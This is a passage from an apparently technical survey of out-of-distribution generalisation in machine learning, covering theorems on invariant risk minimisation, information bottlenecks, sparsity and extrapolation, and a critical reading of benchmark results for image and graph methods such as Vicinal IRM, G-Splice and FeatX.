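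A version of the theorem that avoids all these objections would assume that the invariant features determine the label, the mask is correct, and training redraws the variant features from their whole range for every sample. It would also assume that the network labels the generated samples correctly with a fixed margin, that its output changes at a bounded rate, and that the samples are dense enough for that rate. Then, for each invariant value in the training data, the predicted label is the same throughout the range of the variant features. This version does not mention environments, so the claim that two of them are enough, which made the theorem attractive compared with the one for IRM, matters only for finding the mask.

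### How much overlap a classifier needs

Covering every value is sufficient but hard to achieve. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask what is necessary, and they distinguish two cases. Invariant features are *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. This is usually true when people label clear photographs, since the background does not affect whether they write "cow". The features are *partially informative* if something else in the input still helps predict the label, as colour does in ColoredMNIST.

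Their simplest fully informative example has a bit x_inv that equals the label and a bit x_var that agrees with it 90% of the time, say. Consider the classifier that outputs 1 when

x_inv + 0.9·x_var ≥ 0.95.

This predictor is correct for all four combinations of the two bits, although it gives x_var almost as much weight as x_inv. It also satisfies IRM's constraint in every training environment, however many there are, because its classification error is zero. But if x_var is 2 and x_inv is 0 in a new environment, the sum is 1.8 and the output is wrong.

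In this model, covering every value of the variant feature makes a classifier correct on those values but doesn't make it ignore the feature. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. They assume that the invariant features have a gap between the classes and that every invariant value that appears later also appeared in training. If the training environments also contain every combination of invariant and variant values that will occur, both ordinary training and IRM reach the lowest possible worst-case error, but some of their solutions rely on variant features. If new variant values can appear, both methods fail.

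The combinations of features in the training data matter, not just the individual values. If every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data include both animals and both backgrounds but no cow on sand. Augmenting the variant features can supply the missing combinations.

Covering every value of a variant feature cannot supply missing values of the invariant features. Another theorem shows why those values matter. When a gap separates the classes in training, several dividing lines fit the data equally well. A new environment can contain samples that these lines classify differently, and no algorithm can determine from the training data which line is right. Linear regression avoids this problem because enough points determine a linear function everywhere.

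### Choosing the predictor that carries less information

Ahuja and colleagues also propose a method that does not require coverage of the variant features. It uses the *information bottleneck*, a principle that favours the representation with the least information among those that predict the label well. In the two-bit example, a representation that keeps both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, while x_inv alone has an entropy of 1 bit and still predicts perfectly. x_var alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is wrong 10% of the time. The least informative representation with no errors is therefore the invariant one.

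They prove that this works for linear classifiers when the invariant features are fully informative and the variant ones equal a linear function of them plus independent noise. Any weight on a variant feature adds some of that noise to the output and raises its entropy. In practice, they penalise the output's variance, which is easier to compute than its entropy. The penalty also speeds up learning. In the two-bit example, ordinary gradient descent eventually finds the right rule, but very slowly. When the relative weight on x_var has fallen to 0.001 with the penalty, it is still at least 0.09 without it.

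With partially informative features, the bottleneck can favour the wrong predictor. Suppose the label depends on whether two random bits differ, with 25% noise, while a variant bit matches the final label 90% of the time. The variant bit predicts better and has 1 bit of entropy instead of 2, so the bottleneck selects it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with IRM's constraint. For partially informative linear regression, their guarantee again requires many environments, more than twice the number of input dimensions. Someone who does not know whether the features are fully or partially informative cannot tell in advance whether they need that many.

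### Overlap only on the features in use

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. No data from later dates exist, so we can't rule out "grue" by covering every date. But whether a stone is grue depends on the date as well as its color, so a learner that prefers predictors with fewer inputs will choose "green".

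Their theorem makes this precise. A predictor is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Let f be the true rule, h a learned rule that fits all the training samples, and A the set of features that either of them uses. If both rules are k-sparse, then with probability at least 1 − δ, h has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on A, provided the number of samples is at least

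C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)).

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is once the k features have been chosen. The result holds because whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Those features have the same distribution in training and testing, so h and f disagree equally often in both, however the other features change.

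Unlike Theorem 4.2, this result requires no mask, no generated samples and no second environment. Not knowing which features matter adds only a k log n term. For k = 5, that term is about 46 with 10,000 features and 69 with a million.

The set A has to include the features that h uses, so variant features still matter. If the true rule is x₁ and x₂ is always 0 in training, the rule "x₁ differs from x₂" fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is 1. Sparsity also does not guarantee the right choice among rules of the same size. If every cow in training stands on grass, "grass" is as sparse a rule as "cow-shaped". The theorem still holds for the grass rule, but only for test environments where cows stay on grass. A user can see which features the learned rule uses but not which ones the true rule uses, so they cannot fully check the condition.

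A second version replaces exact matching with a ratio r. Any event on the features in A that has a probability of at least ε at test time must have a training probability at least r times its test probability. The number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/r, which gives a way to estimate how much data augmentation requires. Suppose training draws the variant features uniformly from their ranges, while in a new environment each one stays within a tenth of its range. If the learned rule uses three of them, r is 1/1,000. If it uses 100, r is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for the guarantee to be useful. Augmentation therefore needs far fewer samples when the network uses few of the randomised features.

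With noisy labels, Aaronson and colleagues bound the test error by (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the family and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves. This bound can be too loose to be useful. In ColoredMNIST, treated as two binary features, colour gives opt = 0.15, shape gives λ = 0.25 + 0.25, and the changed relation between shape and colour gives r = 0.46. The bound is then about 1.4, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The colour rule's actual test error is 0.9.

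Sparsity depends on how the data are represented, since a feature such as colour may be spread over many pixels. Aaronson and colleagues therefore also prove a version for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs. The distributions then need to match only on those sums, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to n rather than log n.

### Mixtures of the training environments

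Training data never covers every case, so a method's guarantees beyond that data also matter. The most secure guarantees are for mixtures of the training environments, where a model's risk is never higher than in its worst training environment.

*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) extends this to *regret*, the amount by which a model's squared error exceeds that of the best model for the same environment. The best achievable error in a mixture is at least the weighted average of the best achievable errors in its parts, because a single model has to fit all of them. A model's regret in a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its regrets in the parts, so its largest regret occurs in one of the original environments. Using regret keeps an environment with very noisy labels from dominating the comparison.

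If the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the guarantee also covers new environments where the expected label, as a function of the inputs, is a weighted average of those functions in the training environments. This holds for regret regardless of the noise, but it can fail for plain squared error unless the noise is equally large in every environment.

Neither guarantee protects against a variant feature that changes in a new way. In Arjovsky and colleagues' three-variable example, predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives regrets of 9.1 and 19.0 in the two environments, while using X₂ as the prediction gives regrets of 0.09 and 0.05. Minimising the largest regret, or the largest risk, therefore favours X₂. This is the right choice for mixtures of the two environments, since X₂ tracks Y equally well in all of them.

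Adding a generated environment can reverse the choice. One such environment is a copy of the one with σ² = 20 in which X₂ is replaced by random values that have mean zero and are unrelated to anything else. In this copy, the rule that uses X₁ as its prediction has a squared error of 20, and every other linear rule does worse. The X₁ rule has errors of 10 and 20 in the original environments, so minimising the largest risk across all three selects it. Ordinary training on the three environments together would keep some weight on X₂. Minimising the largest regret would not select the X₁ rule either, because its regret is still 19.0 in the original environment with σ² = 20.

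### The cost of going beyond mixtures

*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) compares mixtures of the training environments' risks with combinations that can have negative weights, as risk extrapolation allows. It describes generalisation as a game with T rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, and an adversary then chooses weights on the training environments' risks. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

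When all the weights are positive, the adversary can force any strategy to have regret that grows with log T. Ordinary training, which chooses the predictor with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far, achieves that rate. So for losses that curve upwards everywhere, ordinary training is as good as any method at interpolation, up to a constant factor.

Negative weights make the game much harder. Suppose a predictor is a single number β, and its risks in two environments are β² and β⁴ + β²/2. With weights of 2 and −1, the combined loss is

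1.5β² − β⁴,

which is −10 at β = 2. The adversary uses these weights whenever the learner picks a β between −1 and 1, where the loss is never negative. Otherwise it puts all the weight on β², which costs the learner at least 1. If the adversary mostly does the former, β = 2 would have been far better, and if it mostly does the latter, β = 0 would have been. Either way, the learner's regret grows in proportion to T.

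If the adversary must fix all its choices in advance, the regret can grow more slowly than T, but guaranteeing this is NP-hard. The lowest achievable rate is √T, and a version of ordinary training with added random noise achieves that rate if it can solve a difficult optimisation problem in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is much harder to compute than interpolation but does not need vastly more data.

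These results count against extrapolating risks without further knowledge. They apply less to FeatX, which extrapolates features and assumes that the label stays the same. That assumption is information that the learner in the game lacks. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that a useful model of extrapolation may need more assumptions than theirs.

### What a network does outside the range

FeatX wraps every value into the known range, so a network trained with it has no training data outside that range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) study how networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, behave outside their training data. They prove that the output of very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on squared error approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. In experiments with networks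 of various depths and widths, the output became close to a straight line almost immediately outside the training data.

A small remaining dependence on a variant feature can therefore leave labels unchanged within the range but change them outside it. For example, if a classifier's score is 1 at the edge of the range and falls by 0.02 for each further unit of the feature, the score reaches 0 and the label changes after 50 units.

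Xu and colleagues also show that if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin, the network converges to that function everywhere as the data grow. If the true function gives the variant features zero weight, the network would therefore learn to ignore them, even at values far outside the training range. This condition on the data is stricter than spanning, which is enough to identify a linear function only when the model itself is linear. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or when some inputs had only one sign. Complete coverage of a range from 0 to 5 fails the condition because it includes no negative values, although centring the features would correct that. Xu and colleagues add that if camels appear only in deserts, some directions are missing and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

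If a function is not linear, a ReLU network cannot learn how it continues outside the training range from more samples within that range. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks could still extrapolate on three such tasks, including finding shortest paths, when the architecture or the input features already contained the nonlinear step. For shortest paths, that step takes the minimum over a node's neighbours, and a network that uses sums instead has to approximate the minimum from the values in its training data.

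## What experiments show about penalties, augmentation and ordinary training

Few users can check the conditions behind the theorems on penalties and augmentation, so much of the case for these methods depends on test results. Ordinary training (ERM) has been hard to beat. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test platform that runs ERM and the specialised methods under the same conditions. Well-tuned ERM matched the specialised methods, which suggests that some earlier gains had come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

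### Photographs, paintings and wildlife cameras

Zhu and colleagues used four DomainBed datasets to test Vicinal IRM, which shifts a network's internal features and keeps the label. PACS mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photo collections, OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Each environment takes a turn as the test set while the network trains on the other three. These are the test accuracies:

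| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.8% | 75.8% | 60.6% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| IRM | 80.9% | 75.1% | 58.0% | 38.4% | 63.1% |
| V-REx | 80.2% | 75.3% | 59.5% | 43.2% | 64.6% |
| Mixup | 79.2% | 76.2% | 61.7% | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| Vicinal IRM | 83.3% | 77.5% | 63.3% | 44.3% | 67.1% |

The full comparison includes 26 methods besides ERM and Vicinal IRM. Seven of them had a lower average score than ERM, and the best scored 2.6 points higher.

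The feature shifts do not account for all of Vicinal IRM's four-point lead over IRM, because the tested version also replaces IRM's gradient penalty with V-REx's penalty on differences in risk. Its gain over V-REx alone is about 2.5 points. Zhu and colleagues do not report results for the shifts without a penalty on these datasets, so the penalty may contribute little or nothing. They also took most of the rival results from an earlier paper that used the same platform and network. That network, ResNet-18, is small by current standards, and the methods might rank differently with a larger model trained on far more images.

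### How the choice of settings can decide the result

Every method has settings, such as the weight on a penalty, and the user must choose them without seeing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method with no rule for this choice is incomplete. Zhu and colleagues use leave-one-out validation. For each candidate setting, they train several models, each leaving out a different training environment, and keep the setting whose models do best on the environments left out.

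DomainBed's version of ColoredMNIST uses each of the three environments in turn as the test set. Zhu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% |
| IRMv1 with feature shifts | 58.3% | 49.9% | 10.0% |
| V-REx | 50.2% | 50.5% | 10.1% |
| V-REx with feature shifts | 50.6% | 59.7% | 10.1% |
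| Shape alone, at best | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the last column's environment, the lowest accuracy possible for any rule based on colour and shape is 10%, and only a rule that always follows colour scores that low. The feature shifts raised the average by about three points but did not make the network any less dependent on colour in the environment where that dependence matters most.

Yet IRM had reached 66.9% on the reversed colours in the original experiment. The validation procedure could explain the difference. With one environment held out for testing and another for validation, each model trains on a single environment, so there are no environments for IRM to compare. If the two remaining environments are the 80% and 90% ones, a model that follows colour in one will also do well in the other, so validation selects for it. If they are the 80% and 10% ones, a model that follows colour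 in one will fail in the other, so validation favours a model that has learned nothing and scores 50%. The accuracies in the table match these outcomes. The test shows that IRM fails when tuned this way, but not that the penalty fails at a good setting.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a distinction that explains some of the variation between datasets. A *correlation shift* changes how a feature relates to the label at values that occur in both training and testing. A *diversity shift* introduces feature values that occur in only one of the two.

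In ColoredMNIST, red and green appear in every environment and only their link to the label changes, so colour undergoes a pure correlation shift. In the coloured digit graphs that Gui and colleagues built, colour never predicts the label, but the test colour doesn't appear in training, so the shift is purely a diversity shift. PACS is closer to a diversity shift, since no photograph or painting looks quite like a pencil sketch.

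Zhu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that IRM and V-REx beat ERM where correlation shift was strong and did poorly where diversity shift was strong. This is unsurprising, because the IRM constraint can rule out a feature only if the feature's link to the label differs between training environments. A network that classifies digits equally well in five training colours already satisfies the constraint, which does not limit how the network classifies digits in a sixth colour.

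Results from graph learning fit this account. Gui and colleagues provide separate versions of their datasets for concept shift and covariate shift, their terms for the two kinds of change, and set aside validation data from both the training environments and new ones. Li and colleagues tested FeatX and G-Splice on ten of the covariate-shift datasets and on three others where text length or graph size changes. On these 13 tests, IRM scored higher than ERM on three, the same on two and lower on eight. V-REx scored higher than ERM on six, the same on one and lower on six. LISA, which mixes selected pairs of samples, scored higher than ERM on nine. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

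The IRM baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Li and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code used 100,000. At low weights, IRM is close to ordinary training, and the two methods scored 77.9% and 78.0% on the coloured digits in familiar colours.

### Retinal photographs from four sources

IRM did better in a medical test. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization*, graded diabetic retinopathy in photographs from four collections of 516 to 3,662 images each. They trained on three collections and tested on the fourth. Their own method modifies Vicinal IRM to shift the internal features whose covariances differ most from the average across collections, instead of choosing features at random.

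They report three measures, including AUC and F1. AUC measures how well a model ranks images by severity, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. F1 is low when a model misses many of the images in a grade or assigns that grade to many images that don't belong in it.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.680 | 34.7% | 0.119 |
| IRM | 0.766 | 35.5% | 0.235 |
| V-REx | 0.749 | 32.5% | 0.202 |
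| Vicinal IRM | 0.776 | 35.6% | 0.242 |
| Shifts chosen by covariance | 0.782 | 35.8% | 0.265 |

IRM's AUC is 0.086 higher than ERM's, a much larger gap than on the everyday photographs. Feature shifts add another 0.01 to 0.016, but differences this small are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

The ERM baseline looks broken, however. On one collection, APTOS, it has an accuracy of 20.1% and an F1 of 0.067. A model that gave every image the same grade and was right 20.1% of the time would have an F1 of 2 × 0.201/1.201, or 0.335, for that grade and zero for the other four, which averages to 0.067. The same calculation for another collection, RLDR, gives 0.098, and ERM scored 0.099. Ordinary training therefore seems to have produced a model that gave nearly every image the same grade on two of the four collections. Beating this baseline is weak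 evidence of how IRM compares with well-tuned ERM.

IRM's accuracy is also less than one point above ERM's, although its ranking is much better. Differences between clinics in how common each grade is could contribute to this. A model can rank patients correctly at a new clinic but give them the wrong probabilities, and therefore the wrong grades, as in Wang and Veitch's example of a retinal sign.

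### G-Splice on artificial and real graphs

G-Splice, which joins graphs and extracts parts of them, produced the largest gain of any method in Li and colleagues' tests. The results are averages over three runs. The HIV scores are AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores for proteins and NCI1 molecules are correlations between predictions and labels, where 0 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | What changes at test time | ERM | IRM | Best rival | G-Splice |
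|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif (artificial) | Graph size | 51.7% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 86.5% |
| Motif (artificial) | Base | 68.7% | 70.7% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
| HIV molecules | Molecule size | 59.9 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| HIV molecules | Scaffold | 69.6 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 72.8 |
| SST2 sentences | Length | 81.3% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Twitter posts | Length | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| DD proteins | Size | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
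| NCI1 molecules | Size | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The gain of 35 points on Motif is far too large to be noise, but Motif suits G-Splice unusually well. Motif's designers built each graph by joining a base to the motif that determines the label, much as G-Splice joins pieces. Li, Gui and Ji worked on both G-Splice and the collection that includes Motif.

On the real HIV molecules and the two text datasets, the gain over ERM is between 1 and 4.5 points, and the gain over the best rival is less than 2 points. For HIV molecules of new sizes, the gain over ERM is about 2.5 times its standard error, which, with only three runs of each method, is suggestive but not strong evidence. The best result on real data is on NCI1, with a clear lead over every rival.

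Ablations, which remove or replace parts of a method, help explain where the gains come from. On Motif graphs of new sizes, training on whole graphs joined together scored 85.1%, while training on extracted causal parts alone scored 77.0%. Joining whole graphs does not involve identifying the invariant part, which determines the label. Its higher score is therefore evidence that larger training graphs help with larger test graphs, but not that G-Splice can find this part.

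How the pieces are joined matters more on the HIV molecules. Placing molecules side by side without connecting them gave an AUC of 60.4, barely above ERM. Connecting them with random edges gave 62.4, and using edges from a trained generator gave 64.5. A diffusion model did about as well as the simpler generator but took 13 times as long to train.

Adding a penalty on differences in loss between the original and generated environments changed the scores little. It raised the HIV score for new sizes from 64.5 to 65.6. The largest gain, about four points on new Motif bases, was smaller than the standard deviation in either condition.

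The comparison also gives G-Splice more chances to do well. Li and colleagues' search covers four penalty weights for IRM, but for G-Splice it allows 63 combinations of how many samples to generate, how many pieces to join and which operations to use, not counting the settings of the edge generator. They chose every method's settings using labelled validation data from environments outside the training set. A user who has such data could also add it to the training set, and none of these experiments compares the methods with ordinary training on the enlarged set.

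### When structure and colour change together

For a harder test, Li and colleagues created FSMotif, another artificial dataset in which a motif determines the label and every node has a colour. Both the structure and the colour are new at test time. There are three motifs, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time if they are equally common.

| Method | New size and colour | New base and colour |
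|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| IRM | 33.0% | 36.8% |
| LISA | 33.9% | 38.2% |
| FeatX | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| G-Splice | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| G-Splice and FeatX | 75.1% | 54.1% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from G-Splice. FeatX adds about three points to it in each column, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points, so the combination may be no better than G-Splice alone. The results show that extrapolating colour is not enough when the structure also changes.

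The wrong augmentation can lower scores below those of ERM. On Motif graphs with new bases and unchanged features, FeatX scored 62.9%, about six points below ERM. On the coloured digits, where the structure does not change, G-Splice scored 25.2%, about three points below ERM. Wang and colleagues use a diffusion-based method to generate new structures and features together, and report better results than earlier graph methods on both structure and feature changes.

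### FeatX and the value of going beyond the training range

FeatX had the highest test accuracy on all five datasets that Li and colleagues used for changes in features:

| Dataset | What is new at test time | ERM | LISA | Best rival | FeatX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Colour | 28.6% | 29.6% | 44.9% | 62.5% |
| Cora citation network | Variety of words | 64.9% | 65.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
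| Twitch players | Language | 49.0% | 45.6% | 52.3% | 52.8% |
| University web pages | University | 14.3% | 16.4% | 24.6% | 32.5% |
| Artificial graph | Node colour | 76.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The convincing gains are again on data with artificial changes. The benchmark's designers added the colours to both the digits and the artificial graph, so the changing feature is separate from everything that matters for predicting the label. On the citation data, the gain over ERM is about one point.

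The Twitch task has two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%, and FeatX's 52.8% is only a little better. The web pages have five classes, so guessing would score 20%, which is more than ERM achieved. Improving from below chance to somewhat above it is progress on a benchmark, but it would not make the model useful.

The ablation that compares interpolation with extrapolation is the most direct test of Li and colleagues' main idea:

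| Alteration | Coloured digits | University web pages | Artificial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolate all features | 29.6% | 15.6% | 81.8% |
| Extrapolate all features | 54.1% | 17.1% | 84.3% |
| Interpolate selected features | 31.7% | 26.2% | 80.4% |
| Extrapolate selected features | 62.5% | 32.5% | 87.6% |

On the coloured digits, extrapolation adds 31 points when the mask selects the features, while interpolation adds only three to ordinary training. This difference is expected if the unseen colour lies outside the range interpolation can reach.

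However, Li and colleagues do not compare extrapolation with the simpler method of drawing each masked value at random from its range. The best competing method on the coloured digits uses a fairly similar idea, since it hides randomly chosen features during training. It reached 44.9% without environment labels or a mask.

LISA's results only partly support the case against interpolation. It barely helped with the new digit colour, but gained about seven points over ERM on the artificial graph and on Motif graphs with new bases. Mixing samples can apparently help even when the test values are new, perhaps because it weakens accidental patterns the network would otherwise learn.

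### Higher accuracy and actual invariance

None of these accuracies directly measures whether a network ignores the variant feature, but in the coloured digit graphs they give a lower limit on how much the network depends on it. Suppose a network's accuracy differs by 10 points between the same digits in a familiar colour and in a new one. Recolouring must then change its prediction for at least 10% of the digits, because an unchanged prediction is either right in both colours or wrong in both.

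ERM's accuracy falls from 78.0% on the familiar colours to 28.6% on the new one, a gap of 49 points. FeatX's falls from 69.5% to 62.5%, a gap of 7. The limits are approximate, because the two tests use different samples of digits and Li and colleagues may have taken the two figures from different stages of training. Still, FeatX seems to have removed much, but not all, of the dependence on colour. It also scored 8.5 points lower than ERM on the familiar colours. A network that only stopped using colour should not lose accuracy there, because colour carries no information about the digit in this dataset. The mask may also alter features that help to identify the digit, which could explain the loss.

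A small accuracy gap between colours would not prove invariance. A network might classify half the digits correctly only when they are blue, and the other half only when they are red. Its accuracy would be 50% in both colours, yet recolouring any digit would change the prediction. Ruling this out requires recolouring individual digits and counting how often the prediction changes.

Overlap between environments in a network's internal features is not enough to show that its predictions are invariant. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of car photographs in the VLCS dataset and found that the distributions from different environments overlapped more after augmentation. But adding random variation to several distributions tends to make them overlap, regardless of how the classifier uses the features.

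Experiments give a clearer answer when they change the variant feature itself, as Veitch and colleagues did by swapping adjectives and Dong and Qin did by attaching graphs. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed in Dong and Qin's tests, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed either the benefit or the drawback of invariance training.
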